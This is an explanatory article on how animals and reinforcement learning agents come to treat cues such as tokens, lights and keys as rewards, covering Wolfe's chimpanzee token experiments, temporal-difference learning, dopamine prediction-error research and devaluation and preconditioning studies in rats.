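# How reinforcement learning agents come to treat cues as rewards

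## What it means for a cue to become a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent, which may be an animal or a computer program, tries out actions and learns to repeat the ones that lead to reward. A cue is anything the agent can observe that has regularly come before reward or together with it, such as a light that comes on before food drops into a tray, or a key that turns up before a treasure chest. The light and the key are not rewards themselves, but agents often come to work for such cues, sometimes about as hard as for the reward. Psychologists have studied how this happens in animals for most of a century, and the same question arises for artificial agents that people train with numerical rewards.

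### Wolfe's chimpanzees

In 1936 the psychologist John Wolfe published experiments on whether six young chimpanzees at the Yale Laboratories of Primate Biology would work for tokens. Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947) describes how he began with a vending machine that dropped one grape into a cup for every white poker chip an animal pushed into the slot. The chimpanzees had cared less for the chips than for their toys, but once they could exchange a chip for a grape, they scrambled for chips and stole them from one another. Wolfe also scattered brass slugs, which fitted the slot but produced no grapes. At first the animals grabbed both slugs and chips, but within a few days all could tell the two apart, and three females who shared a cage left the slugs on the floor.

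Until then the animals had not had to work for the chips. Wolfe therefore introduced a second machine, with a handle that an animal could lift to get one grape at a time. Once the chimpanzees had mastered the handle, he loaded the machine with white chips and let them spend the chips afterwards. They lifted the handle as readily for chips as for grapes, even when it was heavily weighted. They did not work for brass slugs. Their tolerance for delay varied a good deal. A male called Velt stopped working if he had to hold his chips for an hour, while Moos and Bimba would work for chips they could not spend until the next day.

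Moos once collected 185 chips in ten minutes by lifting an eighteen-pound handle. His pace dropped from minute to minute, and Wolfe suspected that the growing pile of chips slowed him more than fatigue did. Wolfe gave him 30 chips before another ten-minute session, and Moos lifted the handle only thirteen times, whereas he nearly always lifted it at least a hundred times when he started with none.

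Wolfe then added chips of other colours. A blue chip could be exchanged for two grapes, a red one for water, and a yellow one for a ride back to the home cage on the experimenter's shoulders. Thirsty animals chose red chips over white and blue ones. DeFulio (2014) describes a more systematic version, in which Wolfe switched what the animals were deprived of every two days, and all three subjects generally chose the tokens that suited their current need.

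*Payday for Primates* is a magazine piece written partly to amuse, but its central finding has held up in the scholarly literature. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite Wolfe's work as evidence that chimpanzees can relate the value of a food to a token and respond to both in similar ways. The effect is not limited to apes. In *Token Reinforcement*, Allen and Kupfer (2023) list later experiments in which rats pressed levers for marbles and pigeons pecked keys to light lamps, which the animals could exchange for food or, for some of the pigeons, water. They also describe the token economy that Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin ran at Anna State Hospital in Illinois, where long-term psychiatric patients earned tokens for looking after themselves and attending activities. Ayllon and Azrin later withdrew the tokens and showed that the patients' improvement depended on earning them.

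The chips had become rewards in some sense. But a chimpanzee might lift the handle because it wants chips, or because it wants grapes and chips can be exchanged for grapes. Most of Wolfe's results fit the second explanation fairly well. For example, an animal that prefers red chips when thirsty is treating chips as money. The brass slugs are weaker evidence than they seem, because they had never been exchanged for anything. To find out whether the animals wanted white chips for their own sake, we would have to make the white chips worthless and see which animals kept collecting them.

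### States, rewards and values

The difference is easier to explain in reinforcement learning terms, with a simpler agent than a chimpanzee. Suppose a program controls a figure in a small maze. The maze contains a locked chest, and the figure needs a key to open it. The agent gets a reward of 1 for opening the chest, which ends the game, and no reward for anything else.

The state, *s*, is the agent's situation at a given moment, including where it stands, whether it holds a key, and whether there is a chest to open. An action, *a*, is something the agent can do in that state, such as stepping left or picking up the key. The agent's policy, π(*a* | *s*), is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. It gives the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*.

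Two further functions describe the task. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward function, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), gives the reward for going from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a*. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) illustrates both with a person in a kitchen. The transition function represents the person's belief that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. The reward function assigns 0 to the fridge and perhaps 10 to the chocolate.

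An agent that cared only about the next reward would never bother with a key. What it should maximise is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, in which later rewards usually count for less:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ₊₁ + γ*r*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₃ + …

Here *r*ₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time *t*. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 1 if it comes on the next step, 0.9 if it comes one step later, and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

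The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect on average if it starts there and follows its policy:

*v*π(*s*) = E[*G*ₜ | *s*ₜ = *s*, actions chosen by π]

The agent rarely knows this average, so it keeps an estimate, *V*(*s*). People call both the true average and the estimate the "value function". The estimate matters more for cues because it is what learning changes.

Now put some numbers on the maze. The agent stands in front of a door, and behind the door there is a key half the time. If there is one, the agent needs one step to pick it up and three more to reach the chest and open it. The reward arrives on the fourth step, so the value of standing in a room with a key in view is 0.9³, or about 0.73. A room without a key is worth 0, since the chest will stay shut. Before the agent opens the door its estimate, if accurate, is 0.9 × (½ × 0.73 + ½ × 0), about 0.33. The sight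 of the key takes the estimate from 0.33 to 0.73, although the reward function contains nothing about keys. All of the key's value comes from the chest. (It reaches the key during learning by way of the temporal-difference or TD error, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old state.)

### Primary rewards and conditioned reinforcers

Psychologists call a reward primary if its value does not have to be learned, as with food for a hungry animal. For an artificial agent, the equivalent is the number that the designer's reward function gives it. Rigoli uses the term "innate incentives" for outcomes that evolution has made attractive or aversive because seeking or avoiding them helped the species survive. He adds that the strength of these incentives can vary, since hunger, experience and individual differences all change how much an animal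 will do for food.

A conditioned reinforcer, or secondary reinforcer, is a cue that can by itself strengthen a new action after being paired with reward often enough. In the standard experiment, which Rigoli describes, rats repeatedly see a light (or some other neutral cue) followed by food. The rats then get a lever they have not used before. Pressing it turns on the light but delivers no food, and the rats press it repeatedly. Because pressing that lever has never produced food, the light must be what keeps them pressing.

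Money is an everyday example of a cue that has become a reward. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner conjectured that a cue becomes an especially strong reinforcer when it has accompanied several kinds of primary reward, as money and school grades have. Rigoli judges the experimental support for this modest at best. DeFulio points out that Wolfe could have tested it with a third token, exchangeable for both water and peanuts, but did not.

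Calling a cue a conditioned reinforcer does not explain why the agent works for it. The rat may press for the light because it expects food to follow, as it always has. Philosophers and AI researchers would then call the light an instrumental goal, which the animal seeks because it leads to something else, and food a terminal goal, which it seeks for its own sake. Rigoli makes the same distinction but avoids the word "goal" because psychologists use it loosely. For example, a volunteer told to read words aloud has, in one sense, the goal of reading them, but may care only about seeming capable or ending the boredom. A person can also seek the same thing both for its own sake and as a means to something else, such as running for pleasure and for health.

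In Rigoli's account, an end is an outcome to which the reward function assigns a nonzero number. This works for his subject, a decision-maker that uses an internal reward function to compare plans, but it applies less easily to artificial agents. Their reward function is usually a piece of external software that produces the training signal, and the finished agent may run without it. What the agent then seeks depends on the policy it learned, and may differ from what the software rewarded.

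### Valued, rewarded and pursued cues

Someone who says that a key "has become rewarding" to an agent may mean any of three things. The key may be a valued cue, whose appearance raises the agent's estimate of future reward. It may be a rewarded cue, to which a reward function assigns reward directly, whether a designer wrote that function or a system learned it. Or it may be a pursued cue, which the trained agent seeks out even where it does not lead to primary reward. These often occur together, which is probably why people confuse them, but each can occur alone.

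A cue has value when it raises an agent's estimate of future reward. An agent might know the maze and plan its route by working out what each action leads to. When it sees a key and there is a locked chest ahead, its estimate rises sharply, as in the calculation above. If someone has removed the chest, the estimate stays at zero and the agent walks past the key. For this agent, the key is a valued cue wherever it opens something, but never a rewarded or pursued one. In a program that keeps a value function, one can check for value by comparing *V* for two states that differ only in whether a key is in view. With an animal, the experimenter has to infer the estimate from other evidence, such as which of two options the animal chooses or whether it salivates when the cue appears.

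A cue can be rewarded without the agent valuing it. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 to the reward function for picking up a key. This bonus is primary reward, just like the 1 for the chest. Suppose also that every chest is unlocked, the nearest is four steps away, and fetching the key adds two steps. Going straight to the chest is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. Fetching the key first is worth at most 0.69, which is 0.9⁵ (about 0.59) for the chest plus 0.1 for the key. An agent that has learned the game well therefore ignores the key, and seeing one does not raise its value estimate, even though picking it up is rewarded. To check whether a cue is rewarded, one can read the reward function. If the function is a learned model that nobody can read, one can give it two transitions that differ only in whether the agent picks up a key, and compare the outputs.

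In animals, the distinction between a valued cue and a rewarded one is contested, because no one can observe a rat's reward function directly. Rigoli argues that a cue first acquires a cached value, a stored estimate that the animal uses without working out again what the cue leads to. This cached value then enters the reward function on which the animal bases its decisions, so a valued cue would become a rewarded one. He rejects as too strict the objection that cached values cannot, by definition, be part of a reward function. Anyone who accepts that a reward function can be learned, he thinks, should be open to this way of learning it. His evidence is that rats may keep working for a cue after experimenters have made the food unattractive. This suggests that the rats were not simply planning to get the food, but whether it shows a change in their reward function or only a stored value they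 failed to update depends on how one models the animal. The distinction is much clearer in artificial agents, because the program represents value and reward separately.

An agent can pursue a cue without estimating its value or being rewarded for reaching it. Some training methods use no value function and instead adjust the policy directly, making actions that came before a high return more likely. An agent trained this way in mazes where every key opened a chest might learn the policy "go to any key in sight". It would then collect keys even in a maze without chests, although it has no value estimate for them and the reward function gives no reward for collecting them.

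Researchers can test whether an agent pursues a cue for itself by putting the agent where the cue is useless and watching whether it still goes after it. But an agent may seek a useless thing simply because it does not know that the thing is useless. Rigoli recounts an experiment by the psychologist Bernard Balleine that shows this problem. Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then fed some of them until they were full. When he gave them back the lever, now without any food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. They had never eaten this food on a full stomach, so they had not learned that it was worth little to them when they were full. Once pressing brought food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials. Someone who saw only the test without food might have concluded that these rats liked pressing levers.

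Natural History describes a similar puzzle. A capuchin monkey called Trader exchanged coloured chips for food with a psychologist inspired by Wolfe's work. Now and then he handed over yellow chips, which got him no food, usually when he had just eaten a lot of his favourite food. The magazine's explanation is that he enjoyed making a deal. He may have, but zoo visitors had earlier given him treats in return for stones and wisps of straw, so he had some reason to think that almost anything might get him food. A convincing test would need an agent that has had ample experience of the cue being useless, and a neutral object for comparison, to make sure that the agent is not just picking up whatever lies around.

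These differences do not always show in how well an agent performs. Suppose one agent seeks chests and picks up keys because chests need them, while another seeks keys for themselves and opens a chest whenever it happens to be next to one with a key in hand. If every training maze has one key with the chest right beside it, the two agents behave alike and earn the same reward. Now suppose both are moved to a maze with ten keys and two chests, with the chests far from the keys, a kind of change that researchers have tried on trained networks. The chest-seeking agent takes two keys and leaves for the chests, while the key-seeking agent stays to gather the other eight. Its designer could not have predicted this from the training scores, because both agents had earned the maximum reward.

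## How value passes from a reward to the cues before it

When an agent first enters the key maze, its estimate *V*(*s*) is 0 for every state. The estimate for a room with a key in view has to rise to about 0.73, although picking up a key never earns a reward. Psychologists discovered part of how this happens by studying how animals learn which cues come before food. Computer scientists later added the step that lets value reach earlier cues.

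### Learning from surprise

In classical conditioning, an animal gets a cue and then food, regardless of what it does. A result called blocking shows that these pairings don't always strengthen the animal's response to the cue. An experimenter first pairs a tone with food until the animal reliably responds to the tone, then presents the tone and a light together before food. When the experimenter later presents the light alone, the animal hardly responds, even though food followed the light every time. Animals that get the tone and light together from the start do learn about the light.

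In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking by assuming that animals learn only when something surprises them. In simplified form, their rule for how much the strength of a cue X changes on one trial is:

Δ*V*ₓ = α(*R* − Σ*V*)

*R* is the strength that the reward can support, and Σ*V* is the combined strength of all the cues present. The difference between them is the surprise, or prediction error. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the error the animal corrects at once. (Rescorla and Wagner split it into one part that depends on the cue and another that depends on the reward.)

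With *R* = 1 and α = 0.5, the value of a single cue rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, approaching 1. In the blocking experiment, the tone's value is already 1 when the light first appears, so the animal fully expects the food, the error is 0, and the light's value stays at 0. If both cues are new, each gains 0.5 on the first trial. Their values then add up to 1, and learning stops.

The rule treats a whole trial as one event, so it cannot deal with cues that follow one another. Ivan Pavlov described an experiment in which his assistant taught a dog to salivate to a metronome that came before food. The assistant then showed the dog a black square followed by the metronome, with no food. After ten such trials, the dog salivated to the square. Under Rescorla and Wagner's rule, the square should have gained no value, because *R* was 0 whenever it appeared.

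### From food to light to tone

The temporal-difference rule solves this by changing what the agent compares its estimate with. After each step, the agent updates the value of the state it has just left:

*V*(*s*ₜ) ← *V*(*s*ₜ) + α[*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)]

The part in square brackets is the TD error, usually written δ (delta). The agent uses its own estimate of the new state's value instead of waiting to see how much reward eventually comes. Pavlov's dog saw the black square and then heard a ticking metronome, which already had a high value, so the error was positive and the square gained value without any food.

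Suppose an animal hears a tone, then sees a light, then gets food worth 1. All values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. The tone comes at unpredictable times, so the value of waiting for it stays at about 0.

| Trial | TD error at tone | TD error at light | TD error at food | Value of tone after trial | Value of light after trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
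| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| After many | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |

On the first trial, only the food produces an error, so only the light, which came just before it, gains value. On the second trial, the light is worth 0.5 when it appears, so it produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the tone gains half of that. Over further trials, the error at the food shrinks and the error at the tone grows. In the end, the light is worth 1 and the tone 0.9, and only the tone still produces an error, because no earlier cue predicts it. If the experimenter now leaves out the food, the error when it was due is 0 − 1 = −1.

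A key in the maze gets its value from the chest in the same way, only more slowly. The agent sees the key four steps before the reward. In this simple version of the rule, value moves back one step per visit, so the key gains none until the agent has opened the chest four times. Many programs speed this up with eligibility traces, which are fading records of the states the agent has recently visited, so that a single error can update all of those states at once.

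### How a cue trains an action

So far the agent has only learned to predict, which doesn't explain why a rat would press a lever for a light. To explain that, the errors must also change what the agent does. An actor–critic agent has two parts. The critic learns values with the TD rule. The actor holds the policy and receives the critic's TD error after every action. A positive error makes the actor more likely to repeat that action in that state, and a negative error makes it less likely.

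Take a rat that has learned that the light is worth 1, and give it a lever it has never used. The chamber has a value of 0 because nothing has happened there yet. The rat happens to press the lever, and the light comes on without food. The TD error is

δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9

and the actor makes pressing more likely. The actor does not receive the reward separately, so an error of 0.9 has the same effect on it whether it came from food or from a light.

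The TD error is the sum of the reward *r*, which contributes primary reinforcement, and the change in value, γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*), which contributes conditioned reinforcement. When no reward arrives, any learning comes from the change in value. The light can therefore reinforce an action because it has value, even when no reward accompanies it. For the basic lever experiment, this weakens the case for Rigoli's proposal that cached values enter the animal's reward function, because the TD rule predicts the same behaviour with a fixed reward function.

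An arrangement like this is useful when rewards are late. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that conditioned reinforcement passes backwards from a goal and bridges the time between an action and its payoff. Experiments with animals supported him: a delay does less harm to learning if cues regularly occur during it. Each cue gives the animal something to learn from straight away. (Designers can do something similar on purpose by adding changes in an estimated value to the reward, which is a form of reward shaping.)

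Standard actor–critic models cannot fully explain reflexive responses to a cue, as Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*. For example, a dog salivates at a bell whether or not salivating brings it a reward.

### Why the effect fades

The critic goes on learning while the rat presses for the light, and what it learns is that the light no longer comes before food. To follow this in numbers, it is easier to use an agent that stores a value for the action itself, *Q*(press), instead of a separate actor. The update has the same form as before:

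*Q*(press) ← *Q*(press) + α[*r* + γ*V*(light) − *Q*(press)]

The light starts with a value of 1 and the press with a value of 0. The discount is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. Pressing turns on the light, which then goes off, and no food comes.

After the first press, the action's value rises to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The light then goes off without food, and its value falls from 1 to 0.5. On the second press, the light's discounted value is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which equals the action's current value, so the action stays at 0.45 while the light drops to 0.25. On the third press, the light's discounted value is 0.225, which is less than the action's value, so the action falls to 0.34. The light falls to 0.125. After the fifth press the action's value is 0.14, and after the tenth it is less than 0.01.

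A cue that has only value is a temporary reinforcer. It can teach an agent a new action, but each use without reward weakens it. How quickly it weakens depends on how quickly the agent learns. If the light's learning rate were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the light would take about 14 unrewarded presses to lose half its value, which is plenty of time for the agent to learn a new action.

The same rise and fall appears in experiments like Pavlov's with the black square. Animals come to respond to the second cue, but the response weakens as the experimenter keeps presenting that cue without food, because the first cue is losing its value too. This makes it hard to build long chains of cues unless the experimenter occasionally repeats the original pairing with food. Wolfe's white chips kept their value because the chimpanzees could always exchange them for grapes.

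### What keeps a cue valuable

Occasional reward is enough to stop the fading. If, after every press, the experimenter takes the lever away and presents the light again, this time with food, the light's value settles into a cycle. It is ⅔ when the rat presses, falls to ⅓ when no food comes, and climbs back to ⅔ after the extra pairing. The value of pressing settles at 0.9 × ⅔ = 0.6, although pressing has never produced food. If food instead follows the light on one press in four, the light's value fluctuates around 0.25.

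The extra pairings work only as long as the agent treats both lights as the same cue. An agent that keeps separate values for "light after pressing" and "light on its own" would soon learn that only the second comes before food, and the value of the light after pressing could then fade.

A value also stops fading if learning stops. Developers often train a neural network and then use it with its connections fixed. Suppose they end training after the second press. The value of pressing then stays at 0.45, and if every other action is worth less, the agent will press the lever for as long as it runs. Each time, the light goes off without food, but no update follows, so the agent keeps pursuing the cue. If training ends before the first press, the light is still worth 1, but the agent can't learn what the lever does. It would press only if it could work out in advance that pressing turns on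 the light.

In large tasks, agents also share value between similar cues. There are too many possible states to store a number for each, so the agent computes values from features of the state, usually with a neural network. This is called function approximation. Changing the value of one state then changes the values of others that share its features. Suppose red keys open chests, blue keys open nothing, and the agent's inputs show only whether there is a key. Every red key that opens a chest also raises the value of blue keys. If the two colours alternate, the value goes through the same cycle as before, and the agent will value each new blue key at ⅔ however many useless ones it has picked up. If its inputs included colour, it could learn to value red keys at 1 and blue keys at 0, but it would need enough experience of blue keys first, and would probably still value the first one it saw.

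### Dopamine and the TD error

Most of the evidence on whether animals also use the TD rule comes from studies of dopamine, a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release in many parts of the brain. Each of these neurons makes hundreds of thousands of connections, so together they are well suited to sending a single number, such as a TD error, to many places at once.

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to press a lever when a light came on, and then received a drop of apple juice. At first, many of the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. As the monkey learned the task, they stopped responding to the juice and fired when the light came on instead. The researchers then added a second lever and an earlier cue, which came on a second before the signal to press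 and showed which lever would deliver juice. The neurons came to fire in response to the earlier cue instead. When a monkey pressed the wrong lever and got no juice, many of the neurons fired less than usual just after the juice would normally have come.

Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997) that these neurons signal a TD error. Much as in the table above, the response begins at the reward, moves to the earliest cue that predicts it, and falls below baseline if the reward fails to come. Researchers had devised the TD rule years before they knew about these responses, so they could not have designed it to fit them.

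A simple TD model doesn't fit all the data, however. If juice comes earlier than expected, the neurons respond to it, as the model predicts. But the model also predicts a dip in firing at the time the juice would normally have come, and Jeffrey Hollerman and Schultz found no such dip in 1998. Later models removed the discrepancy by changing how the animal represents time, for instance by letting an early reward cancel the expectation of the later one.

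The hypothesis is still the usual starting point for research on dopamine. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* describes it as supported by many recordings and by experiments that switch the neurons on or off with light. But some researchers doubt that dopamine simply attaches value to cues. Nasser, Calu and colleagues (2017), in *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, reviewed evidence that dopamine signals play a much broader role in learning than transferring value. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, found that rats did not come to value cues paired with artificial bursts of dopamine, but did link them to the events that followed.

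### A rule that looks back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) posed a more direct challenge in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They proposed that animals learn about cues by looking back from rewards. Suppose a mouse hears a tone 20 times in a session and gets food 10 times, always just after a tone. Food follows half of the tones (the forward relationship), while a tone precedes every food delivery (the backward relationship). The TD rule learns the forward relationship. Under the rival rule, the mouse checks its memory when food arrives and learns how much more often the tone comes before food than chance would predict. It can then work out the forward relationship with Bayes' rule, multiplying the backward proportion, 1, by the number of food deliveries divided by the number of tones, 10/20, to get ½.

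One attraction of this approach is that it gives an animal less to keep track of. Rewards are rarer than cues, so remembering what happened just before a meal is easier than trying to predict something from every sight and sound. Jeong and colleagues call their measure the adjusted net contingency for causal relations, or ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"). They propose that dopamine signals events whose causes are worth learning, including food and any cue that the animal has come to see as a cause of food.

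In simulations, the new rule reproduced blocking and many of the other results that had supported the TD hypothesis. Jeong and colleagues therefore looked for situations in which the two made different predictions. They ran eleven tests on mice while measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core, where the evidence for the TD hypothesis had seemed especially strong.

In the simplest test, mice new to experiments received drops of sugar water at random times, about every 12 seconds on average. The response grew with experience in every mouse, whereas on the TD account it should have been largest for the first drops, which were the least expected. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so a growing liking for sugar is unlikely to explain the increase.

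Another test used two cues in sequence, followed by a reward. Under the TD rule, the later cue should gain value first, as the light does in the table. In the mice, dopamine responses to both cues rose together and separated only later. The researchers also suppressed dopamine in some mice from the second cue until the reward. Under their TD model, these mice should have learned nothing about the first cue, but all of them learned the task and developed a positive dopamine response to that cue.

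The extinction test matters most for understanding how cues lose value. The researchers trained mice to expect sugar water three seconds after a tone, then stopped giving it. The mice soon stopped licking in anticipation, but their dopamine response to the tone stayed well above zero long afterwards. Under the TD rule, the tone's value should have dropped along with the licking. The backward-looking rule updates the link between reward and tone only when a reward arrives, so withholding the reward leaves the link intact. On this account, the mouse stops licking because it has learned that rewards no longer come in this place. When the researchers kept the tone and its reward but added rewards at other times, the dopamine response to the tone declined faster than it had in extinction.

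If dopamine also trains new actions, a cue might keep reinforcing them for longer than the lever calculation suggests, even after the animal has stopped responding to the cue. This is speculative, because these mice only had to lick and had no new action that would produce the tone.

Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out every version of the TD hypothesis. Its predictions depend on what counts as a state for the animal, which a theorist can define in countless ways. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, but a version flexible enough to fit all eleven results might not explain much. Earlier in 2022, Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues had reported a different result, that dopamine responses shift gradually back in time during learning, much as the TD rule predicts.

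Qian and colleagues have since defended forward-looking learning. They gave animals extra rewards, some with a different cue before them and some with none. The rewards without a cue weakened the animals' original association more. Qian and colleagues argue that this favours a forward-looking calculation, because on the ANCCR rule any reward that comes without the original cue should weaken that cue's link to food. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat two cues that come before the same reward as partly equivalent. Every cued reward would then still support a general link between cues and food, which would protect the original association. This is reasonable, since animals are known to generalise in this way, but the explanation works only if they did so in this task.

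Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, paired each of two cues with a different food and also gave rats one of the foods for free. The rats' approach behaviour weakened for the cue paired with that food. Theories that give a cue only a single value have trouble explaining this, because free food makes the whole chamber more valuable, which should make both cues less surprising. To respond less to one cue in particular, the rats must have kept track of which food each cue predicted.

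Supporters of the backward-looking rule have also questioned the fixed learning rate in the calculations above, where the agent learns the same fraction of the error on every trial, however far apart the trials are. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount mice learn from each reward increases in proportion to the time between rewards. An hour with six pairings of cue and reward should then teach a mouse about as much as an hour with sixty. A TD model can match this if its learning rate grows with the time between rewards, but the TD rule doesn't explain why the rate should grow.

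## Experiments on whether animals want the cue itself

A rat that presses a lever for a light may have come to want the light itself, or it may expect food to follow the light as it always has. In the basic lever experiment, the rat would behave the same way in either case. Psychologists have tried to distinguish the two explanations by making the food repulsive before the rat gets the lever, and by changing the order in which the rat learns about its cues.

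### Choosing a fair lever test

The lever needs to be one that has never produced food. In 1938 Bugelski trained rats to press a lever for a food pellet that arrived with a click, and then stopped the food. Rats that still heard the click kept pressing longer than rats that didn't. But as González, Seitz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Elements of a Compound Elicit Little Conditioned Reinforcement*, the click may have prolonged pressing only by keeping the session more like training. Rats have no old habit of pressing a new lever, so the click can't be keeping one going.

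Rats may also press because they like lights or noises. *The amygdala*, a review of that brain region's part in pleasure and pain, describes the common precaution of adding a second lever that does nothing. This shows whether the rats are just pressing whatever they can reach, but a rat that enjoys any light or sound would still prefer the lever that produces the cue. In a stricter version, the second lever produces an equally familiar cue that never came before food.

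### Making the food repulsive

In *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement*, Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) used a devaluation test. First, rats saw a visual cue and then got sugar water. Next, the researchers gave them the sugar together with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick, so that they came to associate the sugar with sickness. Finally, the rats got a lever that showed the cue but delivered no sugar.

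A rat that works out what the cue leads to would value the cue by multiplying the chance that sugar follows it by what the sugar is now worth to the rat. If the chance is 1 and the sugar's worth has dropped from 1 to 0, the cue is worth 0 and the rat has no reason to press. A cached value would still be 1, because the TD rule changes the cue's value only when the cue appears, and these rats never saw the cue followed by the sugar that made them sick.

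The rats kept working for the cue. This is better evidence than Balleine's full rats pressing a lever for food, because Parkinson's rats had been sick after the sugar and had already learned that it was worth less to them. In this report's terms, the visual cue had become a pursued cue, at least for the length of the test.

Rigoli takes the result as proof that the rats valued the cue itself and not as a means to sugar. The result does show that the cue could reinforce a new action when the sugar was no longer attractive, but the sugar may have mattered before then, since a rat could press partly for the cue and partly for the food.

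Rigoli also cites Burke and colleagues (2008), who supported the finding and looked for its basis in the brain. They damaged the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, in some of their rats. According to Rigoli, their results imply that this area links a cue to the food it predicts but does not store the value of the cue itself. If so, a rat might press for a light because the light predicts food or because the rat values the light itself, and these two reasons depend on partly different brain circuits.

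### A cue further from the food

Robert Rescorla reported an experiment in 1980 that used second-order conditioning, in which animals learn to respond to one cue because it is paired with another, as Pavlov's black square was with the metronome. As Rigoli describes it, animals first learned that a visual cue came before food. They then heard a tone before the visual cue, with no food. Once the food no longer appealed to them, they stopped responding to the visual cue but still responded to the tone.

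Spoiling the food had less effect on responses to the tone than to the visual cue, even though the tone was further removed from the food, perhaps because no food came while the animals were learning about the tone. The tone may have picked up the visual cue's value directly, without any expectation of a particular food. Rigoli concludes that the animals treated the visual cue partly as a means to food and partly as an end, and the tone only as an end.

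The TD rule explains why the tone kept its power, but it predicts that the visual cue should have too. To explain why the animals stopped responding to the visual cue, we have to assume they also knew which food it predicted and what that food was now worth. Rescorla and Parkinson also measured different things. Rescorla measured the response that the cue itself triggered, while Parkinson tested whether rats would learn an action to produce the cue. An animal might well stop preparing for food it no longer wants but still press a lever to see the light. Rigoli notes that nobody has yet spoiled the food and then tested whether animals will press a lever for a second-order cue.

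Some evidence from people supports the same conclusion. Cherkaoui (2022), in *Unconscious Associative Learning with Decoded Neuroreinforcement*, compared two explanations of second-order conditioning. The second cue might lead people to think of the first cue and then of the reward, or it might have its own direct link to the reward. Online volunteers learned which abstract symbols or fractal patterns won them money. In one experiment, Cherkaoui then let them discover that a winning picture no longer paid. They still responded to the picture that had gained its appeal from it, which supports a direct link. In a second experiment, making the reward less valuable did not affect responses to second-order cues either.

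Rescorla had expected the timing of the two cues to matter. His work supported a direct link when the cues came one after the other and a chain when they appeared together. Cherkaoui showed the pictures together and still found evidence for a direct link. But choosing between pictures on a screen is very different from working for a cue, so these results are better evidence of how people learn second-order cues than of whether they want them.

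### Changing the order of learning

Sensory preconditioning also separates cached value from inference, by teaching the rats the same facts in a different order. The animal first learns that one neutral cue comes before another, and later that the second cue comes before food. It can then infer that the first cue leads to food, although nothing that followed that cue had value at the time.

Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, tested whether rats would work for such a cue. They used four sounds, A to D, each lasting ten seconds in training. In the first experiment, 22 rats heard A followed by B 12 times and C followed by D 12 times, with no food. On each of the next four days, they heard B followed by two sugar pellets 12 times and D followed by nothing 12 times.

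The researchers then replaced the food tray with two levers. During a 30-minute session, one lever played two seconds of A and the other played two seconds of C. The rats rarely pressed either lever and showed no preference. In another session, the levers played B and D, and the rats pressed more for B. Finally, the researchers removed the levers and put back the tray. The rats spent more time with their heads in it during A than during C, so they had learned that A was connected with food.

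In the second experiment, 15 new rats had the same training with the two stages swapped. They first learned that B came before pellets, then that A came before B. These rats pressed for A about as much as for B.

| | A before B, then B before food | B before food, then A before B |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of training | Sensory preconditioning | Second-order conditioning |
| Worth of B during the A–B pairings | Nothing yet | Already valuable |
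| Did rats look for food during A? | Yes | Yes |
| Did rats press a lever for A? | No more than for C | Yes, about as much as for B |

The TD rule predicts this difference. In the first experiment, B was worth 0 when the rats heard it after A. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error was 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and A gained nothing. By the time B became valuable, A was no longer playing, so A's stored value had no occasion to change. In the second experiment, B was already worth about 1. The error on the first A–B pairing was 0.9, and with a learning rate of 0.5, A's value rose at once to 0.45. (B lost some of its value in this stage because no food followed it, but 12 pairings were evidently few enough for both sounds to remain reinforcers.)

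If the rats had relied on inference alone, the order of training should not have mattered. Both groups had learned that A leads to B and B leads to food. If B is worth 1 because food follows it, A is worth 0.9 in either order. The rats should therefore have worked for A in both experiments or in neither.

The researchers also ran the test because critics had suggested that a rat hearing B before food might think back to A, so that A would gain value from the food without being played. That would have undermined earlier studies that used preconditioned cues to find brain activity reflecting inference alone. If A had gained value this way, the rats should have pressed for it. Sharpe and colleagues also raise the possibility, which they call speculative, that A did not automatically call up the value of the food, even though the rats looked for food when they heard it.

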